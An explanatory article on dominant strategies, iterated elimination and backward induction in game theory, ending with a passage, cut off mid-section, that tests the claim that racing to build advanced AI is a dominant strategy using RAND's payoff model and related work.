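# Dominant strategies, iterated elimination and the claim that racing to build advanced AI is dominant

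## Dominant strategies and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the other players do. A player who has one can choose it without guessing what a rival intends or how clever the rival is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory, two players each have a dominant strategy, yet both would be better off if neither used it. Social scientists have found the same structure in arms races and the funding of public goods, and some people now see it in the competition to build advanced AI.

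### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which is a single choice when everyone moves once and at the same time. A player's payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes by everything that player cares about. In the table below, Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and the first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

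| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff against what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row's best reply is to defect, which yields 3 instead of 2. If Column defects, Row's best reply is still to defect, which yields 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. The only one here is mutual defection, with payoffs 1, 1, because in every other cell at least one player gains by switching alone to defection.

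To state dominance in symbols, write $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for the payoff that player $i$ gets from strategy $s_i$ when the others use the strategies $s_{-i}$. Then $s_i$ strictly dominates an alternative $s_i'$ if

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } s_{-i}.$$

It weakly dominates $s_i'$ if the same holds with $\geq$ for every $s_{-i}$ and with $>$ for at least one. A strictly dominating strategy always does better, while a weakly dominating one never does worse and sometimes does better. In either case, $s_i'$ is called a dominated strategy. A strategy that strictly dominates all of a player's alternatives is strictly dominant, and one that weakly dominates them all is weakly dominant.

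A strictly dominant strategy is the only best reply to anything the other players might do, so if every player has one, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. But a game can have exactly one equilibrium even when no player has a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) contains a game with three moves in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although cooperating beats defecting against a player who picks the third move. Showing that everyone defects in equilibrium is therefore a weaker result than showing that defection is dominant.

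### The prisoner's dilemma

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma. Its four payoffs have traditional names: the temptation $T$ for defecting alone (3), the reward $R$ for mutual cooperation (2), the punishment $P$ for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff $S$ for cooperating alone (0). Any symmetric two-player game with

$$T > R > P > S$$

is a prisoner's dilemma. The inequalities $T > R$ and $P > S$ make defection strictly dominant. The remaining one, $R > P$, makes the result bad for both.

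Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. They wanted to know whether real people would reach the Nash equilibrium when it paid badly. Roth (1993) recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they had one fixed pair of players play the game a hundred times for pennies. Constant mutual defection would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents over the hundred rounds, while constant mutual cooperation would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65.

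Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the Nash equilibrium prediction. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. John Nash objected that the hundred rounds were one large game with many moves, in which each player could react to what the other had done. He was still surprised at how inefficiently the two players had collected their rewards.

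Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician who had supervised Nash's doctorate, added the story of the prisoners a few months later, for a lecture at Stanford in May 1950. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reprints the text of his one-page handout. In it, the police hold two men separately. If one confesses and the other does not, the first gets a reward of one unit and the second pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays one unit, and if neither does, both go free. The payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −2, which are the numbers in the table above minus two. Tucker titled the handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in the textbook *Games and Decisions* by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

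What makes the argument for defecting so strong is how little it needs. Suppose Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability $p$. Row's expected gain from defecting instead of cooperating is

$$p\,(T - R) + (1 - p)(P - S).$$

With the numbers in the table, the gain is $p + (1 - p) = 1$ for any $p$. In every prisoner's dilemma both brackets are positive, so the gain is positive whatever Row believes. Row only has to be rational and know its own payoffs. The conclusion holds even if Row is wrong about Column's payoffs or believes Column is irrational. Game theorists usually also assume common knowledge of rationality (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the dilemma does not depend on it. The argument also doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's.

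### Coordination games, chicken and Deadlock

All of this depends on the order of the four payoffs, and small changes in that order produce quite different games. The table below shows four ways to assign the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $T > R > P > S$ | defect | defect | mutual cooperation |
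| Coordination game | $R > T > P > S$ | cooperate | defect | mutual cooperation |
| Chicken | $T > R > S > P$ | defect | cooperate | mutual cooperation |
| Deadlock | $T > P > R > S$ | defect | defect | mutual defection |

The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used these games to study when states can cooperate without a world government to enforce their promises. The coordination game, often called the stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who surround a stag. If they all hold their places, they eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, that hunter eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each hunter therefore prefers to stay if the others will stay, but to chase a rabbit if someone else is going to leave.

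So neither strategy is dominant, and a hunter's best choice depends on beliefs about the partner, which were irrelevant in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs $R = 4$, $T = P = 3$ and $S = 0$, the expected gain from defecting is $3 - 4p$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner stays with the stag. A hunter should therefore stay only if $p$ exceeds 3/4. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and two hunters who would both prefer the stag can still end up with rabbits because neither trusts the other enough.

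In chicken, two drivers head for each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants to keep going if the other swerves, but to swerve if the other keeps going, since a crash is the worst outcome. Again, no strategy is dominant. The only equilibria in which neither driver randomises are the two outcomes where exactly one swerves.

Deadlock is easier to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma because defection is strictly dominant in both. In Deadlock, however, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so an agreement to cooperate would benefit neither. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. His advice, which he credits to Harrison Wagner, is to consider Deadlock when observing conflict, before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest.

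Evidence that both players defect, or even that defection is dominant, doesn't establish that they face a prisoner's dilemma. That also depends on whether they both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. We can't infer that preference from their choices, because they would defect either way.

Whether a strategy is dominant also depends on which other strategies are available. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma can decline to play, and if either does, both get a payoff between $P$ and $R$. Declining against a defector then pays more than defecting, so defection is no longer dominant, even though the original four payoffs are unchanged.

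### What a dominance argument takes for granted

A payoff table in which one row beats the other supports a recommendation only if two further conditions hold, and either can fail. People often stop at the table without checking them.

One is that the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they get 50,000 dollars each. If only one steals, the stealer takes 100,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both steal, neither gets anything. In money, stealing weakly dominates splitting: Sarah gains by it if Steven splits and gets nothing either way if Steven steals. (Because of that tie the money game has more than one equilibrium. Sarah splitting while Steven steals is another, since Sarah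 gains nothing by switching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry overlooks such cases when it describes mutual defection as the only equilibrium of a dilemma with ties.)

Bonanno objects that the argument for stealing assumes Sarah is selfish and greedy. Bonanno calls a table of monetary outcomes a game-frame, which becomes a game only once the players' preferences are added. Suppose Sarah likes the even split best, then taking everything, then Steven taking everything, and last, nobody getting the money. Splitting is then strictly dominant. If she still likes the even split best but would rather nobody get the money than be cheated out of it, neither choice is dominant, and her ranking is that of the coordination game. The sums of money are the same in both cases. A claim that some strategy is dominant in dollars, or in years of prison, is therefore little guide to what anyone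 should do until its author shows that the players rank outcomes by those amounts.

Dominance reasoning also requires that the other player's choice not depend on one's own. It compares Row's payoffs within one column at a time, holding Column's choice fixed. Repeating the game can violate this requirement. Suppose that in Flood and Dresher's experiment Column had followed a plan that Nash described, cooperating until Row defected and then defecting in every later round. Row would have earned one penny by defecting in every round, but 50.5 pennies by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. Defecting in every round is therefore not dominant in the hundred-round game, even though defection is dominant in each round taken alone.

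The dilemma is more controversial when the two choices are correlated but neither causes the other. Suppose Row plays once against an exact copy of itself, in a separate room, and the copy is certain to reason just as Row does. The two players will then choose alike, so neither can get 3 or 0. If Row cooperates, so does the copy, and both get 2. If Row defects, both get 1. This looks like a decisive argument for cooperating, even though defection is strictly dominant.

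Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take or leave a thousand dollars in a transparent box. Either way, the player also gets an opaque box, which contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the player will leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma as a symmetrical version of this problem.

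Lewis got there by removing inessentials. The prediction need not come first, so long as the player's choice has no effect on it. One good way to predict a person is to put a replica in the same situation and watch, and the replica need not be perfect. The most readily available replica is another human being facing the same choice, which is to say the other prisoner. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand alone. (Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have since argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways.)

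Lewis held that a player should defect, however alike the players are and however certain they are of choosing alike. Row's choice has no effect on the copy's, and whatever the copy does, Row does better by defecting. This is the view of causal decision theory, which holds that the dominance argument requires only that neither player's choice causally affects the other's, as is the case for two people in separate rooms.

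The opposing view, evidential decision theory, has Row weigh each outcome by its probability given Row's own act. Cooperating is then worth

$$p(C_2 \mid C_1)\,R + p(D_2 \mid C_1)\,S,$$

and defecting is worth

$$p(C_2 \mid D_1)\,T + p(D_2 \mid D_1)\,P,$$

where $C_1$ and $D_1$ are Row's cooperating and defecting, and $C_2$ and $D_2$ are the copy's. With an exact copy the comparison reduces to $R$ against $P$, and cooperation wins. Lawrence Davis defended cooperation between sufficiently similar partners in 1977, on the ground that those who stay silent will probably have partners who stay silent too. Leslie (1991) coined the word "quasi-causing" for what a person does to a perfect double. To get a bird killed where the double lives, one need only throw a stone here. This is not true causation, Leslie conceded, but it is just as good for making sure that things get done, and he thought that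 Lewis had failed to yield to the force of his own points.

Neither side has persuaded the other, but they disagree only when the resemblance between the players is strong enough for the stakes. Below that threshold, both theories recommend defecting. Lewis calculated that with a thousand dollars against a million, and value proportional to money, the average chance that the two players make the same choice has to exceed 0.5005. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, treated as measuring how much better each outcome is, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.75.

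## Iterated elimination and common knowledge of rationality

In many games only some of the players have a dominant strategy. The others can still use that fact, because a player who is sure that a rival will never use some strategy can cross it off and look at the game that is left. Suppose two technology developers, a leader and a follower, each choose whether to pause or race. The leader's payoff is listed first.

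| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The follower has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives it 3 instead of 2 if the leader pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the leader races. The leader's payoffs are in the order of the coordination game, so it prefers to pause if the follower pauses (4 against 3) and to race if the follower races (1 against 0). So racing is dominant only for the follower. But if the leader expects the follower to be rational, it can delete the left-hand column, where the follower pauses, and racing is then better for the leader too. Both race and get 1, although both would be better off if they both paused.

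### The procedure

Iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies generalises this reasoning:

1. For each player, delete every strategy that another of that player's strategies strictly dominates.
2. In the smaller game that is left, look for strategies that have now become dominated, and delete those.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The dominating strategy can be a random mixture of other strategies. Suppose that against an opponent's two strategies, a player's first option yields 3 and 0, the second yields 0 and 3, and the third yields 1 and 1. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but choosing between them by coin toss yields 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does, which is more than the third option's 1.

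If only one strategy per player survives, as in the game between leader and follower, the survivors form the game's only Nash equilibrium. Often more survive. The following game, with its strategies relabelled and reordered, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015):

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Y** | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
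| **Z** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Column's strategy E always yields a payoff of 0, and G strictly dominates it. After we eliminate E, Row's strategy X also always yields 0, so we eliminate X next. The remaining four cells form a coordination game, and the procedure stops there.

In a finite game, deleting strictly dominated strategies in a different order doesn't change which strategies remain at the end. A strategy that does worse than another against everything an opponent might do also does worse against any subset of those options, so it can still be deleted later. If the strategy that dominates it is deleted first, whatever dominates that strategy also dominates this one, and in a finite game this chain of dominating strategies must end with one that hasn't been deleted. In an infinite game the chain may never end, and the result can then depend on how the deletions are done. For example,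 if a player receives whatever whole number they name, every number is worse than the next one up. Deleting every number at once leaves no strategies, but deleting every number except 7 leaves 7, because no larger number remains to dominate it.

With weak dominance the order can matter even in a small game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

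Here M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete only T, then R weakly dominates L for Column, and after deleting L the players get 2, 1. If we delete only B, then L weakly dominates R, and after deleting R they get 1, 1. The order matters because T does worse than M only against R, so once R is deleted, T is as good as M and there is no longer any reason to delete it. The usual solution is to delete every weakly dominated strategy of every player at once in each round.

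That convention settles the order of deletion, but the reasoning behind the deletions is still shaky. A player avoids a weakly dominated strategy because the opponent might make a choice against which it does worse, but later rounds require certainty that the opponent won't. In a game that Samuelson published in 1992, Ann's strategy u always gives her a payoff of 1, while d gives her 1 if Bob plays l and 0 if he plays r. Bob prefers l against u and r against d. If Bob rules out d, he plays l. But if Ann is sure that he will play l, she has no reason to avoid d, so Bob was not justified in ruling it out. One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, has players treat a deleted strategy as infinitely less likely than the others instead of impossible.

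### What each round assumes

Each round of deletion adds an assumption about what the players believe.

| Round | Assumption added | In the game between leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each player is rational | The follower races |
| 2 | Each player believes the others are rational | The leader races |
| 3 | Each player believes that the others believe this | Nothing is left to delete |

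Each further round of elimination requires one more layer of belief. The second round also requires the leader to know the follower's payoffs.

The leader doesn't have to be certain, but it does have to be fairly confident. If it puts probability $q$ on the follower pausing, then pausing is worth $4q$ to it and racing is worth $3q + (1 - q) = 1 + 2q$. Pausing is better when

$$4q > 1 + 2q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

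A leader might hold such a belief because it doubts that the follower is rational, or because it thinks the follower fears an accident more than the table implies. The follower has no corresponding threshold, because it gains 1 by racing whatever it believes.

If the number of rounds is unlimited, the full assumption is common knowledge of rationality, though common belief, which replaces knowledge with certainty at every layer, is enough. Rational players with this common belief will use only strategies that survive iterated elimination, and they could choose any combination of those strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, which studies players' beliefs about each other. In a finite game, the deletions end after finitely many rounds, so finitely many layers of belief are enough to justify them.

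In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently reached nearly the same result from a different starting point. They called a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. A strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best reply, so with two players the rationalizable strategies are the ones that survive iterated elimination.

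Rationalizable play need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the three-by-three game above, Row may play Z because Row expects G, while Column plays F because Column expects Y. Both beliefs are reasonable but turn out to be wrong, and the players get 1 each. Nash equilibrium requires beliefs that are correct as well as reasonable. It doesn't require common knowledge of rationality, because two rational players who correctly predict each other's choices are in equilibrium whatever else they believe.

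With three players, a strategy can survive iterated elimination even though it is never a best response to independent beliefs about the other players. Suppose Charles has three strategies. The first gives him 3 if Ann plays u, the second gives him 3 if Ann plays d, and the third gives him 2 if Ann and Bob play either u and l or d and r. Otherwise he gets 0. If Charles thinks that u with l and d with r are equally likely and are the only possibilities, the third strategy is best, with an expected payoff of 2 compared with 1.5 for each of the others. If he thinks that Ann and Bob choose independently, the third strategy is never best. If Ann plays u with probability $\alpha$, the better of the first two strategies gives him an expected $3\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, while the third gives at most $2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$. Bernheim and Pearce originally required independent beliefs, which exclude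 the third strategy here even though iterated elimination would keep it.

### How many steps people take

The game "guess two thirds of the average" requires many rounds of elimination. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The target can't exceed 66.7, so any higher number is weakly dominated. If everyone sees this and avoids those numbers, the target can't exceed 44.4. If everyone also expects the others to avoid them, it can't exceed 29.6. After $k$ rounds the highest surviving number is $100 \times (2/3)^k$, which falls below 1 after twelve rounds. Only 0 survives if elimination continues indefinitely.

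In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel had 67 people play this version in four sessions of 15 to 18 people each. Players sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about 13 dollars). After each round, Nagel wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard.

In the first round of play the average was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. About 10 percent chose a number above 67, so most people avoided the strategies that the first round of elimination removes. But they did not reason much further. Nagel counted steps of reasoning from 50, the average if everyone guesses at random. One step gives 33, the best reply to random guessing, and two steps give 22, the best reply to people who choose 33. Almost half the choices were near one of these two numbers, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond.

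These steps differ from rounds of elimination. The number 33 survives two rounds, yet someone who chooses it may believe nothing about other people's rationality and may just be responding to guesses they assume are random. Nagel also ran sessions with a multiplier of four thirds, where no number is dominated, and the choices there also clustered around steps from 50. A high number also doesn't prove that a player couldn't reason further, because the winning number was about 25 and anyone who followed the argument through to 0 would have lost.

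Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, separated the layers of belief more cleanly with ring games, in which players form a circle and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. One player has a dominant strategy. The player one place before has to believe that this player is rational in order to predict their choice. The player two places before also has to believe that the player in between holds that belief, and so on. Kneeland changed the payoffs of the player with the dominant strategy and observed which players changed their choices. Each person played eight games, with the following results.

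| Level of reasoning | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Rational | 93% |
| Also believe that others are rational | 71% |
| Also believe that others believe this | 44% |
| At least one further layer | 22% |

The leader in the example needs only the second of these levels. On these figures, the argument for deleting the follower's option to pause would describe about seven people in ten, while an argument that needed four rounds would describe about two in ten. But the figures may not apply to other settings. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, argue that the choice of game can affect the measured order of rationality enough to make the measurement invalid.

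### Backward induction and a small doubt

Repeating a game can make the chain of beliefs very long. Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times. In the last round, defection is dominant. In round 99, both players expect defection in round 100 whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and both defect again. Backward induction, which repeats this reasoning from the last round to the first, predicts defection in all hundred rounds. Only the last defection follows from rationality alone. Each earlier round requires one more layer of belief about the other player's rationality, so defection in the first round requires 99 layers.

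Real players often cooperate for much of such a game, as Flood and Dresher's pair did in 1950. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that rational, selfish players might do so too if one of them has a small doubt about the other. In the paper's model, Column assigns a small probability $q$ to Row being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. If Row ever departs from that pattern, it becomes common knowledge that Row is an ordinary rational player, and both defect from then on, so even an ordinary Row has a reason to keep playing tit-for-tat.

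How long Row protects it depends on a comparison. Take payoffs of 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone, and suppose that $n$ rounds remain. If Row breaks the pattern now, Row gets at most 2 and then nothing. If Row keeps to it, the worst that can happen now is −1, and the remaining rounds are worth at least $q(n-2) - 5$. This floor exists because Column can always cooperate until Row first defects, which pays well if Row really is a tit-for-tat player, and because someone playing tit-for-tat never falls more than 3 behind the opponent. So Row keeps to the pattern whenever

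$$q(n-2) - 6 > 2, \quad \text{that is, whenever } n > 2 + \frac{8}{q}.$$

If Column's doubt is one in ten, Row plays tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain, or for the first 918 rounds of a thousand-round game. Defecting against such an opponent lowers Column's payoff, so Kreps and colleagues could also prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on $q$ but not on the length of the game, and the actual number of defections may be much smaller.

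Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because doing so gives both of them higher payoffs. Kreps and colleagues extend this to any number of layers of knowledge about what the other player knows, so cooperation until near the end stays rational as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge.

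However, when only one player's payoffs in each round are uncertain, defection throughout is still the only equilibrium of the kind studied. When each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, some equilibria involve long cooperation, but others do not.

Experiments support the reputation explanation. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) describes tests that varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The subjects' behaviour strongly supported the explanation's prediction. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

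### Surprising moves

Another objection to backward induction is that its assumptions may no longer hold after some of the moves players have to consider. Game theorists usually discuss this using Rosenthal's centipede game. In a version with three moves, Ann can stop the game at once, which gives her 2 and Bob 1. If she continues, Bob can stop it, which gives Ann 1 and him 4. If he also continues, Ann can either stop, which gives her 4 and Bob 3, or continue to the end, which gives her 3 and Bob 6. At the last move Ann would stop, since 4 is more than 3. Bob expects this, so he would stop at his move to get 4 rather than 3. Ann expects Bob to stop, so she stops immediately and gets 2 rather than 1.

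But suppose Ann continues. Bob's initial assumptions ruled this move out, so he has to give up one of them, and it may well be the one he was using to predict Ann's next move. If he now thinks the probability that she will continue again is above one third, he should continue too. And if Ann thought the probability that Bob would continue was above one third, she was right to continue.

Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players stay on the predicted path only because of what would happen if they left it, and that other players would be foolish not to treat a deviation as evidence of irrationality. Reny (1995) argues in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every play of a game, so it can be rational to depart from backward induction even if rationality is common belief at the start.

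Reny had argued along these lines since 1988. Aumann's *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) replied to such arguments with a proof that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, play follows the backward induction path. Binmore accepts that this conclusion follows from Aumann's premises, but objects that the model leaves out how players would respond to a deviation. Aumann's proof assumes that players would choose rationally even at points they know play will never reach. His *On the Centipede Game* (1998) showed that the result holds in the centipede game without this assumption. If it is common knowledge at the start that players will be rational wherever they actually move, there is a last move that play could reach. If that isn't the opening move, the player just before it knows that the game will stop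 at the next turn, and would gain by stopping first. So the last reachable move must be Ann's first. This argument does not depend on what anyone would do after a surprise, but Aumann notes that it does not extend to all games of this kind.

Balkenborg and Winter's *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) found that backward induction requires players to know only that everyone will be rational at later moves. Bob can then treat Ann's surprising move as a lapse and still expect her to stop next time, which is plausible after one lapse but much less so after ten. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2016) traced the disagreement to the phrase "if this point were reached". Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, and Halpern's model shows that Stalnaker and Aumann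 are both right, each on his own reading of the phrase. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim is justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

So the theorem stands, but it is a poor guide to players who can surprise each other and revise their opinions when they do.

### Learning, and arguments that need only one round

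People can also stop using dominated strategies without elaborate beliefs about each other. In Nagel's four sessions, the median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. The players did not reason more deeply over time, since the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, was still two steps. Nagel explained the fall by a simple rule in which people who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and people who had aimed too low aimed higher. Across the sessions with multipliers below one, about 73 percent of adjustments by players who had won nothing fitted the rule.

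A leader could learn to race in the same way. After seeing several followers race, it can expect the next one to race too, without assuming anything about their rationality. But a leader that faces the choice only once can't learn this way.

The follower in the example can conclude that it should race after one round of elimination, without knowing anything about the leader, including whether the leader is rational or how deeply it reasons. If racing were also dominant for the leader, the same would be true of the leader. With the payoffs given here, the leader's decision still depends on whether it thinks the probability that the follower will pause is more than one half.

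## Is racing to build advanced AI a dominant strategy?

The leader in the last section's example raced only because it expected the follower to race. People debating AI policy often make a stronger claim, that a company or country should race no matter what its rivals do.

### Who makes the claim

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. In the race to build it, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this passage as the essence of the view they oppose.

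In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than 53 billion dollars as it works towards superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this reply as typical of critics who think racing is dominant.

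Similar statements followed in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, made much the same argument against a proposed American ban on more advanced AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not ask any company to slow down yet.

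Most of these statements don't amount to a claim that racing is dominant. If the reason to race is that China won't stop, racing is the best reply to racing, which is also true in a coordination game. Racing is dominant only if the United States should still race when China has stopped.

To show that racing is dominant, a proponent has to establish that winning is worth much more than losing, that racing raises the chance of winning, and that this gain outweighs the danger racing adds. Proponents usually also say that no agreement could bind the rivals. Racing could be dominant even if a binding agreement were possible, but the rivals could then escape the dilemma by signing a treaty.

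The two sides would want to escape the race only if both preferred mutual restraint. ITIF also objects that a ban would give up many of AI's potential benefits. Someone who thinks those benefits outweigh the risks even when everyone races is describing Deadlock, a game in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint and so have nothing to negotiate.

### RAND's one-shot model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a simple model of the decision whether to race. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline path (restraint) and a faster path that gives less priority to reducing risk (racing). In the model, exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military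 tasks.

The country that develops AGI first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance of being first is $x$, where $x$ is less than one half. If either country races, each loses $c$, which represents the risk of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are as follows, and the other's are symmetrical.

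| | Rival is restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | $\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| **Racing** | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - c$ |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives the gain from racing. Against a restrained rival it is

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c,$$

and against a racing rival it is

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B).$$

The second expression is always positive, because the country incurs $c$ anyway once its rival races. So racing is the best reply to racing, and it is dominant exactly when $(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$.

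Suppose $A = 10$, $B = 2$ and $x = 0.2$. Racing then raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the left-hand side is 2.4. Racing is therefore dominant if $c = 1$ but not if $c = 4$. The first two rows below show the payoffs in these cases.

| Cost with one racer | Cost with two racers | Both restrained | Racing alone | Both race | Restrained alone | Game |
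|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.4 | Coordination game |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | −2 | −0.4 | Restraint is dominant |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 2 | 2.6 | Chicken |

In the coordination game, a country that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability $p$ expects to gain $2.4 - 4p$ by racing rather than holding back. So it should hold back only if $p$ is above 0.6.

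Only the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing matters here. Abraham and colleagues assume that $B$ is positive, because the second country also benefits as the technology spreads. Aschenbrenner fears that losing means domination by an authoritarian state. If we set $B$ to −20, the left-hand side rises to 9 and racing is dominant even at $c = 4$.

The result that racing is always the best reply to racing depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would change the game, but they don't work out how. Suppose the loss from this risk is $2c$ when both countries race. Each country then adds $c$ to the loss by racing, whatever the other does, so the threshold is 2.4 whether or not the other races. Racing is dominant below the threshold and restraint is dominant above it, as in the third row of the table, so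 there is no longer a coordination game. If the second racer adds much more risk than the first, as in the last row, the game becomes chicken, and each country wants to race only if the other doesn't.

Adding another option can also change which strategy is dominant. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. When the game is played only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

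### When the danger depends on who wins

Roussel and colleagues model two states competing to build superintelligence, each of which either pauses to maximise safety or races. They assume that the winner causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent if it raced and never if it paused. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale.

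A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, and a catastrophe is worth $-C$ to both sides. If the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), a safe loss is worth 0, so $C = 3$ means a catastrophe is three times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

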